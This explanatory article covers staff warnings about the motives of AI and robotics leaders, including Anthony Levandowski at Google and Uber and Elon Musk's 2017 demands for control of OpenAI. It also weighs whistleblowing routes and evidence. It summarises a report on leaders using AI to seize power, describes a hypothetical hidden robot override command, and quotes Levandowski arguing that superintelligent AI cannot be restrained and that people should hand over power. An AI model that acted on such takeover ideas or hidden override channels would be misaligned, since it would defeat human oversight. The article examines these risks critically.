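# Staff warnings about the motives of AI and robotics leaders

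## What it means to warn about a leader's motives

Staff at AI and robotics companies have sometimes warned that the person in charge wanted power over the technology for himself, hid his plans, or should not be trusted with it. The best documented warnings concern the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski at Google and Uber, Elon Musk at the AI company OpenAI and the carmaker Tesla, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A safety engineer's dispute with the robot maker Figure AI raises some of the same questions. Nearly all the claims are about living people, and most are in dispute.

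Warnings about a leader's motives tend to mix two kinds of concern. Motive concerns are about what the leader wants the technology for, while conduct concerns are about specific acts, such as lying, breaking a rule or releasing an unsafe product.

In an invented example, an engineer at a robotics firm hears the head of the firm say at a company dinner, apparently in earnest, that he wants to control the world with robots. He has broken no rule, the robots work as advertised, and the accounts are in order, so the engineer has only a motive concern. Six months later, he tells her team to build a hidden command into every robot that only he can issue and that overrides the customer. She now also has a conduct concern, because he has given a dated instruction that somebody else can look up.

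Researchers and lawmakers have mostly treated whistleblowing as the reporting of acts. A whistleblower, as the term is used here, is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The standard academic definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985), covers the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control, and an ambition is not a practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise describes whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. The engineer would struggle to fit the remark at dinner into any of those categories, however the law would treat it.

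### Why motives might matter more with AI

In most companies, a leader's ambition to seize power is harmless, because he would need many people's help and they would refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power with advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could take over much of that work. A large fleet of robots that obeyed one person would add physical force. The report lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Those leaders run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (some laws define the term more narrowly). Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means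 AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.

If the report is right, the usual approach of waiting until a leader does something wrong and then stopping him can fail. His first clearly wrong act might also be the one that leaves no one able to stop him, and what he once said he wanted would have been the only early warning. The argument needs two premises: that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs, and that one person can direct it without anyone being able to stop him. The second varies from company to company. It is less likely to hold for a chief executive who shares control of the systems with a board and a security team than for a founder with most of the votes and a master password.

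Outsiders also have difficulty detecting a leader's motives. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives intellectual property as the most important reason to look to whistleblowers in this field, because trade secrecy and copyright keep crucial information about AI systems from the public. Outsiders have even less evidence of a leader's private intentions.

Many people would say that companies should judge leaders' acts and not their motives, which are easy to misread. The man at the dinner may have been joking, trying to sell something, or drunk. Beri and Baker (2026) offer some indirect support for this view in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each of 30 well-known whistleblowers, compared several sources and had the benefit of hindsight. They still could not tell in 9 cases whether a grudge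 had played a part, or in 10 whether the person had hoped for social standing. However, the study looked at the motives of the people who reported, not those of their bosses, and the coders left a field blank when in doubt. A colleague who sees a leader every day may also know more about him than a researcher working from articles, though she may judge him less fairly if she dislikes him.

A second difficulty is that the accuser has motives too. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases and an apparent grudge in at least 33 percent, so some people appeared to have both. A grudge does not make a report false, but it matters much more when the report is one person's reading of another's character than when it is a document anyone can check.

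People who want power themselves can also exploit fear of a power grab. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups* at the web forum LessWrong, one reader described a "cynical world" in which guarding against coups means installing allies to run the AI labs and acting against people one dislikes. The reader offered this as something to consider, without endorsing it. The worry is still fair, because a leader cannot disprove an accusation about what he secretly wants, which makes it a convenient accusation for a rival.

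These objections are strong arguments against punishing a leader, but much weaker arguments against taking precautions. A board that sacked its chief executive over one remark at dinner would be acting on very little evidence. If the board instead responded to the remark by asking who can send commands to the robots, the inquiry would take an afternoon and produce an answer that somebody could verify.

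### The routes a concern can take

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who see an organisation getting worse have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. They can complain inside the company or outside it. An internal channel is any route for raising a concern inside the company, such as a manager, human resources, a hotline or the board. The most important feature of each route is who decides what happens next.

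| Route | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, who answers to the leader directly or through others |
| Human resources or a hotline | The company's management, even where an outside firm answers the phone |
| Board | The directors, who can usually dismiss the leader, unless he has the votes to dismiss them |
| Regulator | A public agency, within the limits of the laws it enforces |
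| Court | A judge, though the parties choose what to plead and whether to settle |
| Press | Reporters and editors, once the source has talked |
| Resignation | The worker, subject to whatever she has signed |

The last row needs a qualification, because departing staff sometimes sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company. Someone who leaves without voicing their concerns tells the company very little, and can no longer see what happens there.

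Most employees who report a concern go first to their own manager. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), based on a 2011 US survey, found that 56 percent of first reports went to the employee's supervisor, 26 percent to higher management, 5 percent to hotlines and 3 percent to outsiders. Only 18 percent of those who reported ever went outside their organization, and 84 percent of these had tried inside first. These figures are old, but British data look similar. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) studied 868 people who had called a whistleblowing advice line after raising a concern. Of these, 52 percent had gone first to their line manager and 22 percent to higher management. On the second attempt, 33 percent went to higher management, and each new attempt tended to go to someone more independent than the last.

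In 72 percent of the British cases, the wrongdoer outranked the person who complained. The natural response is to complain to someone above the wrongdoer, which works only if there is such a person. When the concern is about the chief executive, every manager and human resources officer ultimately works for him, and the first person who does not is a board director.

In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, a survey by the accounting firm, 43 percent of board members had held back a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19 percent of employees. Part of the difference may be that board members see more that is worth reporting. Still, four in ten board members said they had experienced retaliation after a report or seen someone else experience it.

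### How often people speak up, and what happens to them

Surveys differ on how many people report the misconduct they see. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, and 72 percent of those who had observed misconduct said they reported it. In the US, the figure fell from 75 percent in 2017 to 64 percent in 2023, according to the same organisation's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025). Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, from the polling company Gallup, gives a much lower figure of 40 percent, although nine in ten people say they would report unethical behaviour.

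Some of the spread probably comes from the wording of the question. The Ethics Resource Center asked about reporting in two ways in the same survey. When people decided for themselves what counted as misconduct, 65 percent of those who had seen some said they reported it. When they were given a list of specific behaviours, the rate was 52 percent, because many employees had seen something on the list without considering it misconduct. The behaviours ranged from bribery to software piracy, and people reported some far more often than others. The rate was 69 percent for theft but only 47 percent for lying to employees, which is the item closest to the complaints about AI leaders. The list had no item for a boss with frightening plans, so the reporting rate for concerns about motives alone is unknown, but it is probably no higher than the rate for theft.

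Loyalty seems to make employees more likely to speak up, as Hirschman thought it would. In the Ethics Resource Center's data, 70 percent of employees who planned to stay three years or more reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 57 percent of those who planned to stay two years or less. So employees who complain are, on average, more attached to the company than those who keep quiet.

Staff who report misconduct often face retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern. In the 42-country survey, 46 percent of those who reported misconduct said they had experienced it. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) gives the same percentage from a separate survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Both figures rest on the employees' own perceptions, some of which their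 employers would no doubt dispute. Among Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases the rate was higher, between 57 and 67 percent, and between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly. These cases are a skewed sample, because problems that managers fix quietly do not attract publicity.

The British advice-line cases also over-represent failed complaints, because people whose complaint has worked have no reason to call. The most common outcome was that nothing happened. Only 16.1 percent of callers believed their first attempt had led to a serious investigation, rising to 24.7 percent for the second. Dismissal and formal reprisals grew more common as people persisted. Vandekerckhove and Phillips concluded that reporting starts to work when the organisation no longer decides whether the concern is legitimate, and that reporting to regulators worked better than reporting to other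 outsiders.

This is a particular problem for concerns about motives, because a regulator can do little without a possible violation. The most effective outside route is therefore mostly unavailable to the engineer from the dinner. Her remaining options are to go to the board, talk to the press or resign.

### How to weigh the evidence

Nobody can observe a motive, so the evidence for one is what the leader wrote, said and did, and what other people remember of it. Four grades of evidence recur in these disputes, ranging roughly from strong to weak.

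The strongest evidence is an email, memo or message written at the time of the events. If the leader wrote it, it proves what he told a particular reader on a particular day, but not that he meant it, since people bluff in negotiations and show off to friends. If a worried colleague wrote it, it proves what the colleague believed at the time, and that the worry came before any firing or lawsuit. If the engineer had emailed a friend on the night of the dinner, people could still say that she misheard the remark, but not that she invented it after losing her job.

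Records can also mislead. The law firm Reed Smith describes an English case in which two honest witnesses gave inconsistent accounts of a meeting eight years earlier. A note from the time supported one of them, but the judge tested it against other factors instead of simply accepting it. The barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row notes in *The importance of contemporary documents* that a judge may also draw an inference when a document very probably existed and the side responsible for it fails to produce it.

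Sworn testimony comes next. The witness risks prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyer can press a leader on what he intended, which almost never happens anywhere else. But an oath protects against lies much better than against mistakes. Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, a passage from the English judgment in Gestmin v Credit Suisse, warned that people believe their memories to be more faithful than they are. Preparing for trial makes this worse. 1 Crown Office Row's *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2021) recounts the judge's observation that witnesses typically make their statements long after the events, having "refreshed" their memories by reading documents. Other judges have resisted turning his remarks into a rule. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) reports one who urged great caution,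 because the remarks were not a statement of legal principle and rested on no expert evidence about memory.

Named recollection, such as an interview or a memoir, ranks below testimony. The speaker has a reputation to lose, and readers can find out whether she was present and whether she had fallen out with the leader. But she faces no cross-examination and may be recalling a conversation from ten years ago. At best, she can establish roughly what the leader said. Her view of why he said it is an opinion, even if well informed.

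Anonymous recollection is the weakest kind of evidence. A reporter may know who the source is and have good reason to believe them, but the reader cannot check for a grudge or tell whether three sources are repeating one story. Such accounts can show that people inside a company were worried, but they are not enough to establish what the leader wanted. People often suffer for speaking, so anonymity is not a sign of dishonesty. Only 4 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but Beri and Baker were working from lists of famous names.

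The order is only a rough guide, because first-hand knowledge matters at every level. An email that passes on gossip shows only that the gossip existed, so a named witness who heard the words may be better evidence. The same standards apply to the accused. A leader's explanation, years later, of what he meant is also a recollection, and he has the most at stake.

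## Anthony Levandowski at Google and Uber

Anthony Levandowski helped to start Google's self-driving car project and later ran Uber's. A real engineer from one of his early companies made a claim about him very similar to that of the invented engineer at the dinner. The reporter Mark Harris quoted the real engineer in a profile of Levandowski that Wired magazine published in September 2017. "He had this very weird motivation about robots taking over the world," the engineer said, and meant it "in a military sense". According to the engineer, Levandowski seemed to want to use robots to control the world, talked about starting a country on an island, and had "always got a secret plan". Gizmodo, a technology news site, quoted the whole statement two months later, and VRROOM's *God Is A Bot, And This Guy Spreads His Word* reproduces the Wired profile.

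Harris did not name the engineer, and an anonymous recollection is the weakest grade of evidence. The engineer had worked at 510 Systems, which Levandowski sold in 2011, so the conversations probably took place at least six years before the profile. In the sentence about controlling the world, Harris supplied the words "he wanted", which appear in square brackets. Without them, it is less clear whether Levandowski meant to command the robots or was merely looking forward to them. However, Harris describes the engineer as a friend of Levandowski's who "fricking loved brainstorming with the guy", so the account did not come from an obvious enemy. Levandowski turned down several requests for an interview, so the profile contains no reply from him.

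Outsiders can rarely check a claim like this, but a lawsuit between Google's car company and Uber made public many emails, texts and sworn statements that show what Levandowski's colleagues were complaining about at the time.

### Complaints inside Google

Levandowski joined Google in April 2007, after making his name with a self-driving motorcycle in a Pentagon-sponsored robot race. Within weeks he had co-founded 510 Systems with two other Berkeley researchers, Pierre-Yves Droz and Andrew Schultz. The company designed a box that combined camera images with location data, and Google bought the boxes for its Street View maps through a Japanese firm, Topcon. Several Google engineers told Harris that they did not know at first who owned the supplier. The discovery "raised a bunch of eyebrows", but Google kept buying. 510 Systems and another of his companies, Anthony's Robots, later supplied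 hardware for Google's first self-driving cars. Levandowski said in 2016 that side projects needed a manager's permission, and that neither his boss, Sebastian Thrun, nor Google objected to his.

By the spring of 2011, some colleagues expected him to lose his job. *Did Uber Steal Google's Intellectual Property?* (Duhigg, 2018), a New Yorker article, describes an email telling a small group of engineers that "Anthony is going to get fired". Instead, Google made him an engineering manager that year and bought both his companies for $20 million. According to two former employees, he had drawn up a plan that reserved the first $20 million of any sale for the founders of 510 Systems, so its ordinary engineers got nothing. He later said that he regretted how it was handled. The engineer who talked to Harris may have been one of those who got nothing, and so may have had a grudge against Levandowski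 as well as a fondness for him.

Another dispute that year was about safety. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, returned from leave to find that Levandowski had altered the cars' software so that he could take them on forbidden routes. The two men shouted at each other, and then Levandowski persuaded Taylor to ride in one of the modified cars. As Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* retells it from Duhigg's article, the car met a situation on the freeway that it could not handle, and a crash followed. Levandowski later defended the episode as a useful source of data and kept his position.

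In 2012, Thrun turned to other work, and Google's co-founder Larry Page put Chris Urmson in charge of the cars. Levandowski thought he should have got the job. Page testified years later that Levandowski and Urmson "had a really hard time getting along".

The following summer, Droz began to suspect Levandowski, his old partner, of running a secret competitor. A supplier had told one of Droz's colleagues that a small company called Odin Wave had ordered a part very similar to one in Google's lidar, the laser sensor the cars use to detect their surroundings. Droz, who by then worked at Google, looked up the company's records. The former lawyer of 510 Systems had set it up, a friend of Levandowski's ran it, and its office was in a building that Levandowski owned. Droz emailed the colleague that the company was created several months after Levandowski "fell out of favor at Google". When Droz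 confronted him, Levandowski denied any involvement, and his name was not on the paperwork. Droz took it no further. He testified in 2017 that he was happy at Google and did not want to jeopardise that by "exposing more of Anthony's shenanigans".

Urmson was less reluctant. On 4 August 2015, he sent human resources an email that began "We need to fire Anthony Levandowski." Two people had told him that day that Levandowski was trying to assemble a group of colleagues whom he could "sell en masse to Uber", according to Jalopnik's *'We Need To Fire Anthony'*. Urmson was a senior employee using a normal internal channel. Google investigated, but Levandowski stayed.

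Urmson had beaten Levandowski to the top job, so he was not a neutral witness, but he seems to have been right about the talks with Uber. Levandowski told investigators the following March that he had been meeting Uber executives since June 2015, according to Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016). He also said that he had asked one of them how much Uber would pay for Google's self-driving team, and that he wanted to learn the team's market value. While still at Google, he had talked to more than 20 colleagues individually about joining his start-up, and held group meetings at his house and on a ski trip.

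In a sworn deposition two years after the email, lawyers asked Urmson about the poor performance reviews that Levandowski had apparently received in 2013 and 2014. Urmson said he had worked hard at first to "mend bridges", but had lost patience with Levandowski's "manipulations and lack of enthusiasm and commitment to the project". "Manipulations" is a judgement of character, but Urmson was describing Levandowski's behaviour on the team, not any plan he had for the technology.

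Google's leaders had reasons to put up with all this. Page's instruction in 2011, according to a court filing that Harris cites, was to "make Anthony rich if Project Chauffeur succeeds". Chauffeur was the internal name for the car project. In November 2015, three months after Urmson's email, the Google executive Astro Teller warned the project's incoming head that Page was worried about losing Levandowski to a rival. Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* describes this message and several others from the trial. In December, Google paid Levandowski a bonus of more than $50 million, nearly twice as much as Urmson got. He resigned without notice in late January 2016, and a human resources executive wrote the next day that Page was "upset" and worried that he would "start something competitive". But once the two companies were in court, Page testified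 that Levandowski's contributions were "quite possibly negative of a high amount".

### Whether anyone complained about his motives

The known internal complaints about Levandowski at Google and Uber were about his conduct, including loyalty, recruiting, undisclosed business interests and reckless driving. The people who raised them could point to an email, a company register or a damaged car. There is no published record of anyone at either company complaining internally about what he wanted robots for.

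The engineer from 510 Systems would have had trouble finding anyone to complain to. Levandowski was one of the company's three founders, and his mother ran the office. Google was a customer, and its managers had little reason to ask a supplier's staff about the owner's motives, including whether he hoped to found a country.

The lack of documented warnings is only weak evidence that nobody at Google was worried. Lawyers in a trade-secrets case ask for documents about trade secrets, so they might never have come across an employee's email expressing worry about robot armies. Droz's testimony also shows that a senior engineer could have a fairly specific suspicion and documents to support it, yet still decide not to pursue it. Someone with only a bad feeling about Levandowski's ambitions would have had even less reason to speak up.

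There is much more evidence for the engineer's remark about secret plans than for the one about controlling the world. Levandowski was negotiating with Uber while Google was paying him, and another former 510 Systems engineer told Harris about a barbecue at which Levandowski urged his guests to resign from Google in "a fully synchronized walkout". If Droz was right about Odin Wave, that was a secret too. The engineer is the only source for the claim about the island.

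Levandowski's secret plans do not prove that he wanted to rule anyone. Duhigg concluded that he was "a brilliant mercenary" who wanted to make as much money from the technology as he could. That would explain the $20 million threshold, the companies that sold to his own employer, and the question to Uber about the price of the team. Some friends saw a third motive, enthusiasm for robotics. Randy Miller, who had known him since college, told Harris that Levandowski believed in "a better world through robotics" and was on a mission. Money and enthusiasm together explain nearly everything in the documents without assuming that he planned to build a robot army.

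### The texts to Travis Kalanick

Of Levandowski's own words, two text messages most closely match the engineer's claim. In August 2016, Uber bought Otto, the self-driving truck company he had founded after leaving Google, and Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, put him in charge of all its self-driving work. On 19 September, Levandowski texted Kalanick, "We're going to take over the world", and then, "One robot at a time".

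Uber gave the court about 400 messages between Levandowski and Kalanick after complaints from Waymo, formerly Google's car project. Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* said the two men "bonded over their ambition" to take over the world. The rest of the exchange suggests a less serious reading. In the messages reproduced in Cakebread's *Fired Engineer's Texts With Former Uber CEO*, Levandowski was "super pumped" about the merger in August and looking forward to a "victory". Three days after the text about taking over the world, he suggested starting something called "faketesla" to make fun of Elon Musk's claims about physics. Kalanick once invited him over to "mastermind some shit". They wrote like two excited men who wanted to beat Tesla and Google, and the robots they were discussing were cars and trucks.

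The wording of Levandowski's messages is not in doubt, but his meaning is uncertain. People sometimes joke about things they really want. The surviving messages may also give an incomplete picture, since in March 2016 Levandowski texted someone about remembering "to delete the iMessages every night". But an executive who only wanted a large share of the taxi market could easily have sent the same two messages, so they are very weak evidence that he wanted to be a dictator.

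The texts and the engineer's statement agree, but they may not be independent sources. The profile that contains the statement also quotes the texts, and the engineer may have read about them before talking to Harris. Levandowski may also have been making the same joke for a decade, and the engineer may have been one of the people who did not find it funny.

### Way of the Future

The profile also revealed that Levandowski had founded a religion. California filings show that he set up Way of the Future as a non-profit religious corporation in September 2015, while he still worked at Google, and that he was its chief executive and president. Its stated purpose was to help create "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. Solon (2017) reports in *Deus ex machina* that the organisation did not reply to a request for more information. A later filing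 with the US tax authorities gave a similar mission and listed Levandowski as "Dean".

He explained himself that November in a three-hour interview with Harris (2017). According to Gizmodo's summary, Levandowski thought that machines would inevitably become smarter than people, and that people should prepare to hand over power gracefully. He thought that trying to restrain such a machine would fail, because it would be "stronger than any chains you could put on", and might make it hostile. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes him arguing that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human deserved to be called a god, even if it could not cause hurricanes. He insisted that the church was not a prank, and said that he would not take a salary from it.

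If Levandowski was sincere about the church, he probably wasn't planning to run the world, the most alarming reading of the engineer's statement, because he expected everyone, himself included, to end up as a well-treated pet. His beliefs do fit the engineer's first sentence, about robots taking over, and someone who heard him talk this way in 2010 might have mistaken a prediction for an ambition. The words "in a military sense" remain hard to explain, since he described a peaceful handover.

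Others doubted his sincerity. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that his motives may not have been entirely altruistic, and notes that he would have been "at the helm" during the transition. That position could have given him considerable power even though he preached submission. Gizmodo's writer wondered whether the church was a way for him to return to AI without an employer, or to get publicity without discussing the lawsuit. But Levandowski registered the church 17 months before Waymo sued, when he had a very well-paid job in AI, so neither theory explains why he founded it, though either could explain why he chose to talk about it in late 2017.

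Levandowski stated this religious motive in a public filing, and no reporter seems to have noticed for two years. Any board or colleague could have asked him about it.

### How the records came out

Google began an internal investigation in the summer of 2016, after Levandowski had left and Uber had bought Otto. That December, a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of an Otto circuit board that closely resembled one of Waymo's own. Waymo sued Uber on 23 February 2017. In a public statement, Waymo (2017) accused Levandowski of installing special software to access its design server, downloading 9.7 gigabytes of confidential files, connecting an external drive to a laptop, and then wiping the laptop to hide the evidence. Uber denied wrongdoing and said none of Waymo's technical files had reached it.

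Levandowski was not a defendant. Waymo's lawyers questioned him for six hours on 14 April, and he invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 400 times, according to IEEE Spectrum. The lawyers therefore learned nothing from him about his intentions. Kalanick said in a deposition, summarised in MLex's *Uber discloses redacted version of Kalanick deposition* (2017), that Levandowski was expecting a bonus from Google and had downloaded the documents to make sure he got it. Waymo dismissed this theory as without merit. Uber fired Levandowski on 30 May because he had not fully cooperated with its own investigation, according to Krisher's *Uber fires autonomous car researcher involved in lawsuit* (2017).

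By then, Uber's lawyers had known about much of his conduct for more than a year. Levandowski had insisted that Uber defend him and Otto against lawsuits as a condition of the sale, according to testimony reported by The Drive. In March 2016, law firms for Uber and Otto hired the investigators Stroz Friedberg to find out whether he and four colleagues had taken confidential material from Google or broken their obligations to it. Uber signed the purchase agreement in April, long before the investigators had finished, although its lawyers had asked for their preliminary findings.

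Levandowski told the investigators that he still had Google information, and that he had found, in a closet, five disks containing source code and designs for Google's cars. He said he had reported the disks to Uber, where one executive told him to preserve them and Kalanick told him to "do what he needed to do". He said he then had them shredded at a shop in Oakland, where he paid cash and took no receipt. The investigators went to the shop with his photograph. Nobody there recognised him, but the manager found a receipt for the destruction of five disks, dated three days after the meeting with Uber, with an illegible signature.

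Investigators from Stroz Friedberg found about 50,000 Google work emails on Levandowski's laptop and considered it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had kept. He also tried to empty the laptop's trash folder while in their office, though it was already empty. Levandowski said that Google engineers routinely kept work files on personal devices. The investigators did not reject all of his conduct as suspect, but accepted that many of his deletions might have been honest attempts to get rid of material he was not supposed to have. The investigation covered files and recruiting, so they had no reason to ask about his purpose in building robots.

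The report is dated 5 August 2016, and at first only lawyers could read it. In June 2017, a magistrate judge ordered Uber to produce the investigation material. Levandowski, but not Uber, asked a higher court to block the order, and lost in September. The ruling led to what William Alsup, the judge in charge of the case, called an "avalanche" of documents. The report entered the court file on 2 October.

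Richard Jacobs emailed his resignation to Uber's leadership on 14 April 2017, with allegations about the company's conduct. On 5 May his lawyer sent a 37-page letter to Uber's associate general counsel. The allegations ranged from deliberate destruction of evidence to hacking and corporate espionage. Uber reached a confidential settlement with him. Judge Alsup learned of all this only on 22 November, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, when federal prosecutors who had interviewed Jacobs in a criminal investigation wrote to him. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order* (2018), nobody had mentioned Jacobs or his letter in the civil case "despite months of grueling discovery". The judge held a two-day hearing and postponed the trial to February.

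Jacobs had raised his concerns internally, in writing, with Uber's leaders, but the court learned of them through a separate investigation that Uber did not control. His letter was about Uber's conduct as a company and does not support the claim that Levandowski wanted power. Judge Alsup did not treat the allegations as proven. He refused to let the case become "a trial on Uber's litigation practices or corporate culture", and told Waymo to prove its claims about eight trade secrets with admissible evidence.

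### Settlement, pardon and return

The trial began on 5 February 2018, but Waymo and Uber settled within days, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's trade secrets. *Uber CEO Says It 'Sure Looked Like' Levandowski Took Google's Files* (Newcomer and Chang, 2019) reports that Uber paid about $245 million in shares.

In August 2019, federal prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he had not stolen anything. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick at Uber, said "it sure looked like he did", but added that Uber had taken great care to keep the information out of its systems. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He never served any of it, because Donald Trump pardoned him on the last night of his first term, with encouragement from the investor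 Peter Thiel, among others. Google had won a $179 million claim against Levandowski, which drove him into bankruptcy. The MIT Press Reader reports that Uber paid off most or all of his debts and left him with a substantial sum.

The criminal case established that Levandowski took something that belonged to Google. Like the civil case, it did not settle whether he did so for money, for the sake of his robots or for power, because prosecutors did not need to show that his ambitions went beyond a competitor's business.

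Levandowski went back to building autonomous vehicles and in 2018 started Pronto, which automates trucks and other machines for mines and quarries. InvestMETS's *Pronto 'officially' acquired by Kalanick's Atoms* names Kalanick as its lead investor. In 2026, Pronto became part of Atoms, Kalanick's new robotics company, which Fortune (2026) describes as serving the food, mining and transport industries. That September, the Financial Times reported that Atoms was also developing robotaxis, with Levandowski leading the work, and that Uber had invested $100 million in the company. According to Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, Atoms replied that it has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". Popa also writes that the litigation over Levandowski cost Uber close to $350 million and that the affair contributed to Kalanick's removal as chief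 executive. Kalanick does not appear to hold this against Levandowski. He has said that he stands by "every decision I made at Uber", according to Roberts (2026) in *Travis Kalanick is back*.

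## Elon Musk's demands for control at OpenAI and over Tesla's robots

In September 2017, two of Elon Musk's OpenAI co-founders warned him by email that the company they were about to form together could give him sole control of AGI. He did not have that control at the time. The full email is now public. No published record shows anyone at Google or Uber telling Levandowski what they feared he wanted robots for.

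Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. They did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and through OpenAI's blog posts. Both sides have quoted the emails selectively.

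### The plan for a company

By mid-2017, the founders doubted that a charity could pay for AGI. In July, when OpenAI had 55 staff, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the hardware might cost up to $10 billion. Brockman reported the next day that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more, and that he and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August, an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event." OpenAI (2024) reproduces these messages in a timeline it published to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company.

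Six weeks of bargaining followed. Brockman later testified that he and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and keeping 11 percent each, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. So the two were willing to give Musk a majority, although he may have wanted a larger one. On 4 September, Shivon Zilis, his liaison to OpenAI, texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent.

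Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever in the early hours of 13 September. He would have the right to appoint four directors, because he would supply most of the first round of investment, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes, his "min comfort level". He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

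In its summary of this email, OpenAI quotes the words about initial control but omits the rest of the sentence. That is unfair to Musk, but the rest of the sentence helps him less than it seems to. Under his plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block every newcomer. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, so his control would have ended quickly only if he had let it. His shares could also have given him control. Brockman and Zilis had discussed when, if ever, the board would become a traditional one, which shareholders normally elect. A majority shareholder could then choose the directors.

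Musk may not have noticed any of this. He wrote in the same email that he was "super tired", and lawyers would have rewritten the rules before anybody signed them. But he went ahead with the company. OpenAI says he told the others that he would also need to be chief executive, and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

### The reasons he gave

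OpenAI says Musk told his co-founders on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he said he needed and deserved a majority, and that he wanted full control because he had suffered in the past from not having it. The post also says that when the group discussed succession, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

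These statements are an opponent's recollections. OpenAI published them seven or more years after the calls, while Musk was suing it, and neither post includes notes of the conversations. A journal entry Brockman wrote in November 2017 gives some support to the point about Mars. He recorded a conversation with Zilis and noted that Musk would not put his personal money on the line for OpenAI because he was "not going to give up on mars". Neither post has such support for the remark about Musk's children, which sounds the most like a plan for a dynasty.

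According to notes of a call that September, Musk said that the new company should be "essentially philanthropic", that the nonprofit should continue in some form, and that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. His lawyers later quoted the first phrase to show that he had wanted OpenAI to remain a charity. OpenAI responded by publishing the full sentence, in which he asked how to turn the nonprofit into some type of corporation. Both readings are partly right, because he wanted the company to have a charitable purpose and also wanted to run it.

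### The email of 20 September

Sutskever sent the email to Musk and Altman on the afternoon of 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman. It said that he and Brockman had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had several serious concerns but had not raised them because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

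Their main point to Musk was that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had said he did not want this, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". For example, he had said that he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the post so that everyone would know who was in charge.

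They feared that as the company came closer to AGI, Musk would choose to keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary". He had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company that was really on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it, so the threat of what Hirschman called "exit" would stop working just when they needed it.

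In the email, Sutskever and Brockman made their case without settling what Musk wanted. He was worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they said they were too. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...". This argument works even if Musk was sincere, because he could later change his mind and the structure would still be in place. It also raised a concern he could address, for example by offering to give up a board seat, whereas he could not have proved that he had no secret wish to rule. A weakness is that the two men said some other structure could avoid the danger but did not describe one.

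The part addressed to Altman is shorter and in some ways harsher. They told him that he had been right about many things, but that they had not been able to trust his judgements fully because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they could not tell what he was trying to achieve. They did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

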